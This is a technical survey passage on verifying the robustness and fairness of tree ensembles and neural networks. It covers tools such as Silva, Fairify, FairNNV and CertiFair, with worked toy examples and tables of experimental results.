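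In the two-tree example, an applicant with x1 = 0.55 whose x1 can change by up to 0.1 has a box from 0.45 to 0.65. All four leaves are reachable in this box, so bounding each tree separately only shows that the sum is between −2 and 4. Silva can split the box at Tree 1's threshold of 0.5. Tree 1 outputs −1 up to 0.5, where Tree 2 can only output +2, so the sum is 1. Tree 1 outputs +2 above 0.5, where Tree 2 outputs at least −1, so the sum is at least 1. Both pieces lead to approval, so Silva does not need to split the second one along Tree 2.

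If an ensemble is stable, Silva has to settle every piece, so the order makes little difference. For unstable ensembles, it uses best-first search, starting with the pieces that a heuristic rates as most likely to contain a counterexample. Once the search finds two inputs with different labels, it stops and Silva returns a box of counterexamples. Ranzato and Zanella took an altered image of a handwritten 7 from one such box. No pixel's brightness had changed by more than one of 255 steps. The original forest of 100 trees had recognised the 7, but it tied between 2 and 7 on the altered image. Silva treats a tie as a different result because it compares sets of labels.

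For ℓ∞ perturbations, the splits introduce no error because the perturbation set is a box, and a test on one feature cuts a box into two smaller boxes. In a neural network, by contrast, a layer of weighted sums generally turns a box into a slanted shape that no box matches exactly. Boxes can also be inexact for trees with other kinds of perturbation or test. A box around an ℓ2 ball includes corners outside the ball, and a test such as x1 + x2 ≤ k cuts a box diagonally. Ranzato and Zanella proved that their algorithm is complete for any family of shapes that represents the trees' tests exactly, and suggest octagons for tests on two features.

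### Running times

Ranzato and Zanella used the 10,000 MNIST test images to compare Silva with VoTE, an earlier verifier that also divides the input space into boxes. Each pixel could change by one brightness step out of 255. "Robust" is the percentage of images that the ensemble classifies correctly and stably, according to Silva.

| Ensemble | Trees | Maximum depth | Accuracy (%) | Robust (%) | Silva | VoTE |
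|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 25 | 5 | 85.7 | 16.3 | 4 s | 8 s |
| Random forest | 50 | 5 | 85.8 | 17.8 | 576 s | 833 s |
| Random forest | 75 | 5 | 86.2 | 19.8 ± 0.4 | 8,289 s | over 7 hours |
| Boosted | 75 | 5 | 94.8 | 91.3 | 1 s | 4 s |
| Boosted | 100 | 10 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 147 s | 974 s |
| Boosted | 150 | 10 | 96.7 | 92.2 ± 0.4 | 9,459 s | over 7 hours |

Doubling the random forest from 25 to 50 trees multiplied Silva's running time by 144. For the two largest ensembles, Silva's limit of 60 seconds per image left some images undecided, which accounts for the ± 0.4. Across all of Ranzato and Zanella's experiments, the share of inputs found robust differed between the two tools by up to 3.6 percentage points. Two exact verifiers should agree on the same ensemble, but these ensembles were trained separately. Ranzato and Zanella could not explain the gap.

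The boosted ensembles were much more robust than the forests and much faster to check, but the opposite was true on Sensorless, a dataset whose inputs are 48 measurements from electric drives. Silva took 14 minutes to check a random forest of 35 trees with depth 10 and nearly seven hours to check a boosted ensemble of 30 trees with depth 7, and the forest was nearly twice as robust.

### A person who is neither white nor black

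One-hot encoding gives each category its own column of 0s and 1s, so a box can contain inputs that could not describe a real person. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of a forest of two trees that vote for label A or label B. Tree 1 tests the "white" column and Tree 2 tests the "black" column.

| Input (white, black) | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a white person | A | A | A |
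| (0, 1), a black person | B | B | B |
| (0, 0), nobody | B | A | tie |

To check fairness for the white person, Silva takes as input a box in which both columns range from 0 to 1. It correctly reports that the forest is unfair, but returns (0, 0) as the counterexample.

The verdict becomes a false alarm if we swap the two leaves of Tree 2 and add a third tree that always votes A. Both real people then get A by two votes to one, but (0, 0) gets B by two votes to one, so a verifier that considers the whole box still reports the forest as unfair.

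This gets worse with more categories. A feature with ten possible values becomes ten columns, which have 1,024 combinations of 0 and 1, but only ten of those are valid. Ranzato and colleagues add conditions that allow exactly one 1 per categorical feature, which leaves only those ten. The analysis stays exact if the boxes and these conditions together represent the similarity relation precisely.

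### Conditions that cover every applicant

Silva checks one person at a time, but a single verdict for the whole input space would often be too crude. An earlier method by Ignatiev and colleagues checked whether sensitive features ever affect a model's decisions, and it could prove only two of 40 models fair. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm for tree ensembles that finds conditions under which a sensitive feature cannot affect the decision and writes them as readable formulas. In the toy network with a protected attribute, "the credit score is at most 0.1" was a condition of this kind.

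The first stage, a data-independent stability analysis, uses only the trees to produce a list of suspect boxes. Together, these boxes must contain every input whose label could change if its sensitive features changed. One way to build the list is to compare pairs of boxes with different labels. If two such boxes overlap in every non-sensitive feature but have different ranges for a sensitive one, both go on the list, because the ensemble may give different labels to two people who differ only in sensitive features. The listed boxes can also contain inputs whose labels could not change this way, because the overlap may be only a small part of each box.

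The second stage describes everything outside the suspect boxes. Calzavara and colleagues give an example with two of them:

Box 1: 1 < x1 ≤ 5 and 3 < x2 ≤ 8
Box 2: 4 < x1 ≤ 7 and 2 < x2 ≤ 6

An input is outside Box 1 if x1 ≤ 1, x1 > 5, x2 ≤ 3 or x2 > 8. It is outside Box 2 if x1 ≤ 4, x1 > 7, x2 ≤ 2 or x2 > 6. Four of these eight conditions rule out both boxes on their own: x1 ≤ 1, x1 > 7, x2 ≤ 2 and x2 > 8. The algorithm then combines the other four in pairs. "x1 > 5 and x2 > 6" rules out both boxes, as does "x1 ≤ 4 and x2 ≤ 3", but "x1 > 5 and x2 ≤ 3" still overlaps Box 2. Together, the four single conditions and the two pairs that rule out both boxes cover everything outside them.

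Each round adds a test to the candidate formulas. The user can stop after any round, and the conditions found so far remain valid. Calzavara and colleagues also proved the algorithm complete, meaning that if it runs to the end, its conditions cover everything outside the suspect boxes. If the first stage was only approximate, some people inside those boxes may also get fair treatment, but the formulas will not cover them.

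They tested the method on random forests trained on three datasets: Adult (predicting income from US census records), German (credit risk) and Health (predicting mortality from medical records). Sex was the sensitive feature. The table shows their largest forests in the main comparison, with 13 trees of depth up to six, after six rounds. The random inputs are 100,000 artificial people per dataset.

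| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Test set without a proof (%) | Random inputs without a proof (%) | Time for the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.0 | 0.6 | 23.5 | about 30 min |
| German | 73.0 | 41.5 | 57.1 | about 5 min |
| Health | 81.0 | 2.0 | 25.9 | 13 s |

On Adult, nearly a quarter of the random inputs have no proof, although the test set alone would suggest that sex almost never matters. Many of those inputs probably combine features in ways that no real person does, but others may resemble members of minorities who are rare in the data, which is one reason Calzavara and colleagues give for wanting global guarantees. On German, 37.5 percent of the test applicants are in suspect boxes. A further 4 percent have no proof only because the search stopped after six rounds, and a seventh round supplied the missing proofs.

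On Adult and Health, the ten most useful formulas cover about 90 percent of the test set. For German, the top formula applies to people with no checking account, a known savings balance and no other instalment plans. Changing such an applicant's recorded sex never changes the predicted risk, whatever their other features. Another formula gives the same guarantee for people with no checking account, no other instalment plans and a critical credit history who ask for between 250 and 7,464.50 marks. An applicant whom none of the formulas covers has not necessarily suffered discrimination.

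The main weakness is that running time grows exponentially with the number and depth of the trees, and forests of 13 trees are small by practical standards. Calzavara and colleagues report that the stability analysis took six seconds on the Adult forest, so it is not the bottleneck. According to the lateral-spreading paper, a newer framework that combines mixed-integer programming with SMT solving handles ensembles of 800 trees. The framework checks whether changes to chosen features can change the output. Recent work such as *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) also measures how much of the input space such changes affect.

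### Training trees to be fair

A fast verifier can also guide training. *Fairness-Aware Training of Decision Trees by Abstract Interpretation*, by Ranzato, Urban and Zanella, introduces Fairness-Aware Tree Training (FATT), which uses Silva to score candidate trees. A tree's fairness score is again the share of people in a dataset for whom the tree is fair.

FATT starts with a population of 32 trees and improves it with a genetic algorithm that swaps branches between trees, grows or prunes them at random, and favours trees with a high value of 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × fairness on the training data. The experiments used five datasets, including Compas (reoffending) and Crime (violent crime rates in US communities). The table compares single FATT trees with ordinary random forests. In it, two people count as similar if they differ slightly in certain numerical features (for example, by up to about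 four years in age on Adult) or differ only in sensitive attributes such as gender or race. All figures except the number of leaves are percentages.

| Dataset | Forest accuracy | FATT accuracy | FATT balanced accuracy | Forest fairness | FATT fairness | FATT leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 82.8 | 80.8 | 61.9 | 77.5 | 95.2 | 43 |
| Compas | 66.6 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 30.9 | 86.0 | 75 |
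| Crime | 81.0 | 79.5 | 79.4 | 32.1 | 75.2 | 11 |
| German | 76.5 | 72.0 | 52.5 | 90.0 | 99.5 | 2 |
| Health | 85.3 | 77.9 | 73.6 | 2.9 | 97.0 | 84 |
| Average | 78.4 | 74.9 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 90.6 | 43 |

Ranzato and colleagues report in their summary that their trees are on average 35 to 45 percent fairer than naturally trained ensembles and 3.6 percent less accurate, where both figures are percentage points. In their detailed results, the average fairness gain is 32, 35 or 44 points, depending on which of three similarity relations they use.

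A constant classifier is perfectly fair, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) is 50 percent. The German tree has only two leaves and a balanced accuracy of 52.5 percent, so its fairness of 99.5 percent means little. The Crime tree is more impressive because it more than doubles the fairness score and loses only 1.5 points of accuracy.

Much of the improvement comes from making the trees smaller. Ranzato and colleagues also trained ordinary single trees with the depth and minimum leaf size that FATT had found, but with no reward for fairness. On average, this raised fairness from 52 to 70 percent and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. FATT reached 91 percent, so the size settings alone account for nearly half of its gain.

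Small trees are also quick to verify. Silva took less than 0.1 milliseconds per person for every FATT tree, compared with about two seconds per community for the Crime forest, which had 14,148 leaves. The number of leaves is a poor predictor of verification time, since the Health forest had 2.6 million leaves but took only about three milliseconds per person.

### Ensembles that are easy to verify

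Another approach keeps the ensemble but restricts where its trees may place thresholds. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) studies "large-spread" ensembles, in which different trees' thresholds for the same feature are far apart. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, a feature can move only within a range of width 2ε, so if thresholds in different trees are more than 2ε apart, changing a feature can affect at most one tree. The worst results of all the trees can then occur together, and a verifier can analyse each tree separately and combine the results. The two-tree example has thresholds at 0.5 and 0.6, so it meets this condition only when ε is below 0.05. The change of 0.1 used earlier can move x1 = 0.55 across either threshold, which is why adding up the separate minima gave an impossible total.

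CARVE, the verifier for large-spread ensembles, checked one on the whole MNIST test set in 129 seconds, while Silva took 14,448 seconds on a traditional ensemble. The two tools analysed different ensembles, so the speed-up comes from the restricted training as well as the verifier. In a separate memory test, Silva left 168 images undecided even with 100 gigabytes available.

That work covered ensembles that decide by majority vote. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) extend it to boosted trees in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* and prove that verification takes polynomial time for ℓ∞ perturbations but remains NP-hard for other norms. Most other norms limit the combined change across all features, so an attacker must choose which trees to target. Each tree requires a different amount of change and has a different effect on the total score, so the choice is like packing a knapsack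 with a weight limit. For these cases they provide a pseudo-polynomial algorithm, whose running time depends on the size of the numbers involved as well as the size of the ensemble, and they report that it performs very well in practice.

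## Comparing pairs of inputs: individual fairness and global robustness of neural networks

Unlike tree ensembles, neural networks have no boxes that a verifier can compare in pairs, so verifiers need other ways to look for two similar people who get different decisions.

In the earlier credit example, the toy network with b = −0.1 gives the applicant (0.5, 0) a score of 0.4 and the applicant (0.5, 1) a score of −0.1, although they differ only in the protected attribute x2. Checking a known applicant for a single binary attribute takes only two runs of the network and doesn't require a verifier. A verifier becomes necessary when similar people may also differ slightly in other features, or when the claim covers every possible applicant.

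### Why claims about every applicant are harder

A fairness claim about all applicants has no expected label, since different people may rightly get different decisions. Suppose the toy network ignored x2 and computed z = x1. It would approve exactly the applicants with credit scores between 0.1 and 0.9 and be fair with respect to x2. A robustness verifier applied to the whole input space would still report a violation, because some applicants are approved and others are not. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, give this as the reason robustness verifiers do not work well for fairness. When they gave α,β-CROWN two copies of a network merged into one, it found counterexamples within seconds but was not effective at proving fairness.

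Two copies of the network are enough to state the claim, but the bounds are loose if the verifier treats the copies separately. Suppose two applicants' inputs differ by at most 0.01 in each coordinate. On the unit square, interval arithmetic puts each score between −1.1 and 0.9, so the two scores could differ by as much as 2. Tracking the difference directly gives a much tighter bound. The two values of z differ by at most 0.02. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, so h1 and h2 each differ by at most 0.02 between the copies, and the scores differ by at most 0.02 + 2·0.02 = 0.06. An applicant with a score above 0.06 therefore stays approved after any such change in inputs.

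*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) develops this idea for real networks. Its tool, TwoSafe, propagates pairs of inputs through the layers together and bounds the difference between them. It can verify networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could. The paper also relaxes the confidence-based definition of global robustness by ignoring label changes when the new prediction has low confidence. More networks can satisfy this version, but it allows a tiny change in the input to turn a confident approval into a low-confidence refusal. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies splitting, the technique that made local verification complete, to global robustness.

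### FairNNV: a sample of individuals

*FairNNV* (Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) avoids the global problem by checking one person at a time. The tool takes a person's record from a dataset, flips the protected attribute, and computes the exact set of outputs the network can produce for inputs within a chosen distance of the modified record. If all those outputs give the original label, the tool certifies the person.

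FairNNV represents the possible values at each layer as star sets, which extend zonotopes by allowing any linear constraints on the noise terms. Like zonotopes, star sets represent weighted sums exactly. A ReLU whose input can be positive or negative splits a star set in two, so a network with N neurons can produce up to 2ᴺ sets.

Tumlin and colleagues tested nine networks with 11 to 202 neurons, using 100 randomly chosen people for each. The networks were trained on three datasets: Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing, which records whether customers of a Portuguese bank took out a term deposit. The protected attribute was age for Bank Marketing and gender for the other two. The table shows the results when only that attribute changes.

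| Dataset | Certified, three networks (%) | Total time per network |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87–89 | 0.6–0.7 s |
| German Credit | 74–77 | 0.6–0.8 s |
| Bank Marketing | 84–89 | 0.6–0.7 s |

These checks are fast because each one compares only two points. When Tumlin and colleagues also let numerical features shift by 0.02 to 0.1, the certified shares fell, most steeply on Adult, and the total time per network rose to between a few seconds and several minutes. They stopped each run after 600 seconds and counted the remaining people as unknown.

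The guarantee covers the 100 sampled people and, in the second experiment, a small region around each flipped counterpart. The share of 89 out of 100 can also serve as an estimate for the whole dataset, with a sampling error of about six percentage points, but not for people unlike those in the dataset. FairNNV has since become a module of the verifier NNV3. For larger networks, VeriVITAL's *Fairness Verification (FairNNV)* documentation describes the option of approximate output sets, which produce more "unknown" verdicts.

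An experiment in *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) shows how much a sample can miss. Khedr and Shoukry checked fairness on the Adult dataset both in neighbourhoods around the training examples and over the whole input space, which they divided into one part for each combination of categorical features. With a tolerance of 0.03 on numerical features, they certified 100 percent of the neighbourhoods but only 66 percent of the parts. With a tolerance of 0.05, the shares fell to 81 and 6 percent. The global share rises back to 66 percent at a tolerance of 0.1, which cannot happen with a single network because a larger tolerance only adds pairs to compare. The rows of the results table therefore probably come from different networks, but the gap between local and global results appears in every row.

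Tumlin and colleagues also used their tool to examine adversarial debiasing, which trains a network together with an adversary that tries to guess the protected attribute from the network's output. On three Adult networks, debiasing brought the rates of favourable decisions for men and women closer together and changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points. But the debiased networks generally had lower certified shares than the originals. Tumlin and colleagues suspect that debiasing works on the observed data but fails in regions with few examples. A simpler possible explanation is that women have lower average values of some useful feature, and the network equalises the rates by giving women a bonus. Flipping gender would then change more decisions.

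### Fairify: one region at a time

Biswas and Rajan, in *Fairify*, set out to cover the whole input space. Giving two copies of a network directly to the SMT solver Z3 settled only one of their 25 networks in 30 hours. Fairify therefore simplifies the problem first:

1. Divide the input space into regions by cutting features with many possible values into shorter ranges.
2. In each region, use interval arithmetic and small solver queries to find neurons that are always off, and remove them.
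3. Ask Z3 for a pair in the region that differs only in the protected attribute and gets different labels.
4. If Z3 reaches its time limit, also remove neurons that seem to be inactive, and try again.

Suppose the first step cuts the toy network's credit score into ten equal ranges. In the range from 0.3 to 0.4, the input of h2 is never above −0.1, so h2 is always off and Fairify can delete it without changing any decision. The solver would prove fairness for the lowest and the highest range, where the network declines everyone, and find a counterexample in each of the other eight.

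In the fourth step, which is riskier, Fairify runs the network on 1,000 random inputs and removes neurons that never activate and whose values stay small compared with those of active neurons. A rare input might still activate a removed neuron, so a proof obtained this way applies only to the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the reduced networks instead of the original.

Their 25 networks had 10 to 318 neurons. Most came from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share models, and the others from earlier research. Limited to 30 minutes per network and 100 seconds per solver call, Fairify refuted fairness for 19 networks and left six undecided. It refuted fairness for three more when both limits were doubled and the regions were cut more finely. Biswas and Rajan call the settled networks "verified", but Fairify refuted fairness for all of them and did not prove any network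 fair for everyone.

The results for individual regions are more varied. The table lists seven networks from the 30-minute runs. The protected attribute is age for Bank Marketing, sex for German Credit and race for Adult.

| Network | Neurons | Regions | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing 6 | 35 | 510 | 354 | 156 | 0 |
| Bank Marketing 4 | 318 | 510 | 30 | 1 | 479 |
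| German Credit 3 | 23 | 201 | 6 | 195 | 0 |
| German Credit 4 | 24 | 201 | 199 | 2 | 0 |
| Adult 9 | 12 | 16,000 | 342 | 399 | 15,259 |
| Adult 3 | 71 | 16,000 | 1 | 16 | 15,983 |
| Adult 4 | 221 | 16,000 | 0 | 0 | 16,000 |

A proof for a region covers every possible applicant in it, including people who are in no dataset. A bank could in principle use German Credit 4 for the 199 proved regions and send other applications to a human. However, that network classifies only 70.7 percent of applicants correctly, and 70 percent of the people in the dataset are good risks. A network that labels nearly everyone a good risk would be about as accurate and just as easy to prove fair.

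The regions also differ greatly in how many real people they contain. On Adult 3, Fairify took 21 seconds to find a counterexample among people in their eighties who work 51 to 60 hours a week. Both members of the pair are 89 years old and work 59 hours. The pair refutes the claim about all inputs, but a lender might reasonably care more about other regions.

For each region of the input space, FairQuant computes the range of possible scores for each value of the protected attribute. If these ranges guarantee that both groups get the same label, the region is fair, and if they guarantee different labels, it is unfair throughout. Otherwise, FairQuant splits the region and repeats the check on each part. In a hiring example with 30 pairs of applicants, the first split, on the interview score, certifies 12 pairs, and the next certifies six more. Kim and colleagues report that FairQuant often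 finished within seconds on networks for which Fairify ran out of time after 30 minutes. FairQuant also calculates the share of the input space it has certified.

### Two copies and a confidence threshold

Athavale and colleagues aim for a guarantee that covers every input the network classifies with enough confidence. They give Marabou two copies of the network and the conditions for ε-κ-robustness or ε-κ-fairness. Marabou needs piecewise-linear functions, but the softmax that produces the confidence is curved.

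With two classes, the confidence in a class depends only on the difference t between its score and the other one, through the sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Athavale and colleagues replace this curve with 35 line segments. With n classes, the exact formula subtracts from s₁ the logarithm of exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ). This logarithm lies between the largest rival score and that score plus log(n − 1), so they use these two limits instead. The resulting confidence can be wrong by up to

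(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)²,

plus a small error from the line segments. The formula gives 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three and 0.33 for five. Proofs remain sound if the verifier lowers its threshold by the possible error, but some reported counterexamples may then have a true confidence below the threshold that the user asked about.

The experiments used one network of at most 50 neurons for each of German Credit, Adult, Law School (predicting whether students will pass the bar exam) and COMPAS. The table shows the fairness results.

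| Dataset | Protected attribute | Threshold κ | Marabou's answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | gender | 0.5 | proved | 10 s |
| German Credit | age | 0.5 | proved | 11 s |
| COMPAS | gender | 0.5 | counterexample | 7 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.5 | counterexample | 18 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.99 | counterexample | 26 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.999 | proved | 171 min |

The German Credit proofs cover practically every possible applicant, since a two-class network's confidence is never below 0.5. Fairify did not achieve this. However, the network in these proofs is only 71 percent accurate, again barely better than labelling everyone a good risk.

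COMPAS has three classes, so the approximation matters. Athavale and colleagues ran the original network on the counterexample and got a confidence of 0.969. The network is therefore unfair with respect to ethnicity at every threshold below 0.969 and fair at 0.999. Thresholds in between remain undecided, including 0.99, even though the table lists a counterexample for it.

The robustness proof for German Credit may be empty, as the toy network's was at κ = 0.6. Athavale and colleagues report that the German Credit network is globally robust "for all input distances" once the confidence reaches 0.75. If these distances include every pair of applicants, a single applicant above the threshold would force everyone else to have the same label. But Marabou found differently labelled pairs at lower thresholds, so in that case no applicant has a confidence above 0.75 and the proof covers nobody.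 Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, point out that the experiments did not check whether any input reaches the threshold. They also could not reproduce the reported running times of less than a minute for most queries, as some of their repeated runs took several minutes.

### Training for fairness

Khedr and Shoukry's CertiFair adds a fairness penalty to the training loss. The ideal penalty would be the largest difference in score between any two similar people, but this is too hard to compute at every training step. CertiFair instead uses an upper bound that covers all pairs of people, similar or not. This bound is zero only if everyone gets the same score, so a large weight on the penalty pushes the network towards a constant output.

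After training, a complete verifier checks two copies of the network for each combination of categorical features. The certified share is the percentage of combinations without a counterexample. The networks in the table have two hidden layers of 20 or 30 neurons each, and two people count as similar if they differ only in the protected attribute. "Positive" is the share of people who receive the positive label, and all figures are percentages.

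| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary → fair | Positive, ordinary → fair | Certified, ordinary → fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.6 → 82.3 | 20.8 → 18.1 | 1.8 → 97.9 |
| German Credit | 75.3 → 72.7 | 79.0 → 83.1 | 14.8 → 92.6 |
| COMPAS | 68.3 → 65.1 | 61.6 → 66.0 | 47.2 → 100 |
| Law School | 87.6 → 84.9 | 21.4 → 17.5 | 34.2 → 70.1 |

Accuracy falls by two to three points, and the share of positive decisions shows that none of these networks is constant. Accuracy can fall further when similar people may also differ slightly in their numerical features. On Law School, it then fell by almost eight points to 79.9 percent and the positive share dropped from 21.5 to 9.1 percent, but Khedr and Shoukry could still certify only 52 percent of the combinations. On German Credit, they eventually certified every combination by increasing the weight of the penalty, but accuracy was then 66.3 percent, lower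 than if everyone had been labelled a good risk.

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, instead start from a network that is already fair and try to preserve its fairness during training. The starting network has tiny random weights, so it has learned nothing yet and is easy to verify. Fairify proved all six starting networks fair for the whole input space, in 2 to 38 minutes each. During training, the method randomly replaces some people's protected attributes with other values, so that these attributes should have no systematic influence on the weights.

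For example, if an attribute is coded as −1 or +1, the updates to a weight on that attribute have opposite signs for the two groups. If the random replacement makes both values equally likely, these updates cancel out on average, and a weight of zero should stay at zero. But a batch of 64 people may contain 35 with +1 and 29 with −1, which leaves a small update. Using an approximation for small steps, Zhang and Sun prove that each updated network is "expected to be" fair. They then describe the final network as guaranteed to be fair, which is a stronger claim than the proof supports. They did not run Fairify on the trained networks, although it could have shown whether they were fair.

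In their tests, flipping the protected attribute changed no test-set decisions on any of the six datasets, whereas it changed 74 percent of decisions for an ordinary network trained on Law School. Accuracy was on average 0.7 percentage points lower than with ordinary training, though on COMPAS it fell from 72.5 to 67.8 percent. Training took only 2 percent longer.

### Networks made of logic gates

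Another option is to choose a type of network that solvers handle well, such as a logic gate network. After training, each gate reads two bits and applies a Boolean function to them, such as "and", so the network has no weights or ReLUs. Training selects the function for each gate, while the connections between gates are random and fixed.

Numbers enter such a network as a series of yes-or-no answers. With the bits a for "x1 is above 0.1", b for "x1 is at least 0.9" and p for the protected attribute, two gates reproduce the toy network's decisions:

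g = a and not b
approve = g and not p

To check fairness, a SAT solver receives two copies with the same a and b but different values of p, and looks for different outputs. It finds a = 1, b = 0, which describes everyone with a credit score above 0.1 and below 0.9. The translation into Boolean logic is exact, so approximation cannot cause false alarms.

Kresse and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on the four datasets used by Athavale and colleagues and on a version of Adult with five income classes. Each class has its own output bits, and the network predicts the class with the most 1s. The confidence is that class's share of all the 1s. The solver then searches for the lowest confidence threshold at which no counterexample exists.

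With gender or ethnicity as the protected attribute, all these searches finished within eight hours, except on German Credit with more than 100 gates per layer. Single queries could be much faster, taking less than ten seconds on a COMPAS network with 300 gates per layer. For the fairness thresholds, Kresse and colleagues also confirmed that some input reaches the required confidence. They could not always confirm this for global robustness. On Adult, no input reached the required confidence once each numerical feature could change by four or five bits.

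Accuracy does not seem to suffer at this scale. Apart from the smaller COMPAS models, the networks matched or exceeded the accuracies that Athavale and colleagues reported, and the largest Adult networks reached 83.4 percent. The yes-or-no encoding loses detail because it divides each number into at most 20 ranges, or five on German Credit, and the network cannot distinguish values in the same range. That is tolerable for age or working hours, but could be a problem where small numerical differences matter.

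### The proxy objection

Removing the protected attribute from a network's inputs is a much easier way to guarantee the same decision for people who differ only in that attribute. Neither CertiFair nor the method of Zhang and Sun was compared with a network trained without the attribute, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy they lost was necessary to lose.

Other features can still stand in for the attribute. Suppose that x2 in the toy network is one of two postcode areas instead of ethnicity, and that 90 percent of one ethnic group and 10 percent of another live in area 1. Among applicants with a credit score of 0.5, the network approves 10 percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second. Yet changing an applicant's ethnicity never changes the decision, because ethnicity is not an input. Khedr and Shoukry acknowledge this problem and cite evidence of discrimination in housing,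 criminal justice and education by systems that do not explicitly use sensitive attributes.

A wider similarity relation helps only if it lets the proxy vary. One of Fairify's queries treats people as similar when their ages differ by up to five years, but this doesn't help if their postcodes must still match. If the relation covers everyone with the same credit score, whatever their postcode, the pair (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1) becomes a counterexample again. Fairify can handle this kind of relation. For example, one query on the Adult networks checks whether race affects the decision when marital status may also differ. Biswas and Rajan ran six wider queries, two for each dataset. Depending on the query, Fairify settled 21 or 22 of the 25 networks within an hour. It refuted fairness for every network it settled, as its results for the narrow relation implied.

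It is hard to decide how many features to let vary. Postcode, occupation and shopping habits may each reveal little about ethnicity but together reveal a lot. If the relation lets all three vary, the network can no longer use them, even for legitimate purposes, and if it lets every feature vary, only a constant classifier passes.

Causal definitions try to be more selective. Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced counterfactual fairness in 2017, which asks what decision a person would have received if their protected attribute had been different and everything that depends on it had changed accordingly. FairNNV uses the same name for a simpler test that flips the attribute and leaves all other features as they are. The original idea requires a causal model. For the postcode example, this could be a function f(e, u) that gives the area where a person lives, based on their ethnicity e and all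 other influences u. A strict version of the requirement is

for all x1 and u: C(x1, f(0, u)) = C(x1, f(1, u)).

This condition also compares two runs, so a verifier that handles two copies of the network could in principle check it if f is piecewise linear. The condition holds automatically for people who would live in the same area whatever their ethnicity. The network violates it for someone with a credit score of 0.5 who would live in a different area if their ethnicity were different.

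The proof would depend on f being right, and data on who lives where cannot generally establish what would have happened to the same person with a different ethnicity. A lender and a regulator who assume different functions could correctly prove opposite verdicts on the same network. Fairify, FairNNV and CertiFair do not use causal models, so their proofs do not rule out this form of discrimination.

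## Finding, checking and counting counterexamples

A single bad input, or a single bad pair, refutes a claim about all inputs, so most verifiers look for one before they attempt a proof. The usual search method is projected gradient descent. To refute the claim that every score in P(x) is above zero, it works as follows:

1. Start at x or at a random point in P(x).
2. Compute, for each input, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the score.
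3. Move every input a small step in that direction. If this leads out of P(x), go back to the nearest point inside.
4. Stop if the score is zero or less. Otherwise return to step 2 until the steps run out.

At radius 0.21 around (0.75, 0.25), the toy network with b = −0.1 has two tiny triangles of counterexamples. A hundred random samples would usually miss both, but gradient descent reaches one of them from almost any starting point because the score falls steadily on both sides of its peak.

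The search can also move away from a counterexample. The same network approves (1, 0.4), where z = 0.6. Suppose each input may change by up to 0.27 but must stay between 0 and 1. The score falls as z rises from 0.6, so the search lowers x2 and gets stuck at (1, 0.13), where the score is 0.03 and the network still approves. The counterexample (0.73, 0.67), with a score of −0.04, lies on the other side of the peak. A restart from a random point would find it about 56 percent of the time, but for a network with thousands of inputs nobody knows this percentage in advance.

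Other searches do not use gradients. NNV tries a fixed number of sampled inputs, and SobolBox concentrates on the most extreme outputs because its developer expects violations to be most likely there.

Searches vary widely in how many counterexamples they miss. In the 2026 competition, SuperSimple's quick gradient search came fairly close to the winner's total. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (2022) reports a much larger gap. In 108,000 experiments, verification found 49,978 violations, while the strongest gradient attack found 27,703. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that no counterexample exists. The α,β-CROWN team built the SoundnessBench benchmark to exploit this weakness. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every claim in its 2025 version was false, and the designers hid some of the counterexamples where gradient search struggles to find them.

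### Candidates from failed bounds

When a bound fails to prove a claim, branch and bound tests whether the point with the lowest bound is a counterexample or a false alarm. Drefine, the verifier in *From Counterexamples to Confidence* (Afzal, 2026), also uses the false alarms. It starts from DeepPoly's bounds. If they are inconclusive, a solver looks for values for all the neurons that satisfy the bounds but violate the claim, and drefine runs the real network on the corresponding input. If the network behaves correctly there, drefine identifies neurons whose values in the solver's answer cannot be reconciled with the real ones. It then replaces the approximation of those neurons with their exact behaviour, so the same false alarm cannot recur.

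For the toy network with b = 0.25, the solver would return x1 = x2 = 0.5 with h1 = 0, h2 = 0.25 and a score of −0.25. In the real network, h2 is 0 at this input and the score is 0.25. Only h2 is wrong, and treating h2 exactly is enough to prove that the network approves everyone.

Afzal tested drefine on 8,496 robustness queries about handwritten digits. DeepPoly settled 4,633 of them, and drefine's two variants together settled about 5,440. α,β-CROWN settled 6,261, even though each tool was limited to one CPU. However, drefine settled 132 queries that α,β-CROWN and three other leading verifiers left open.

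### Running the classifier on a claimed violation

One checks a claimed counterexample by confirming that the input is in P(x) and running the classifier on it. In the 2026 competition, Agate, an early-stage tool by David Shriver, had 955 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Shriver reports in Ladner and colleagues that a last-minute bug in the tool's processing code made the counterexamples invalid.

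The check is less reliable when the score is very close to zero. With b = −0.1, the toy network's exact score at (0.95, 0.05) is 0, which means decline. A computer using standard 64-bit floating-point numbers calculates 0.95 − 0.05 as 0.8999999999999999 and gets a score of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷, which means approve. Someone who checked the counterexample by running the network would therefore reject it, even though it is mathematically correct.

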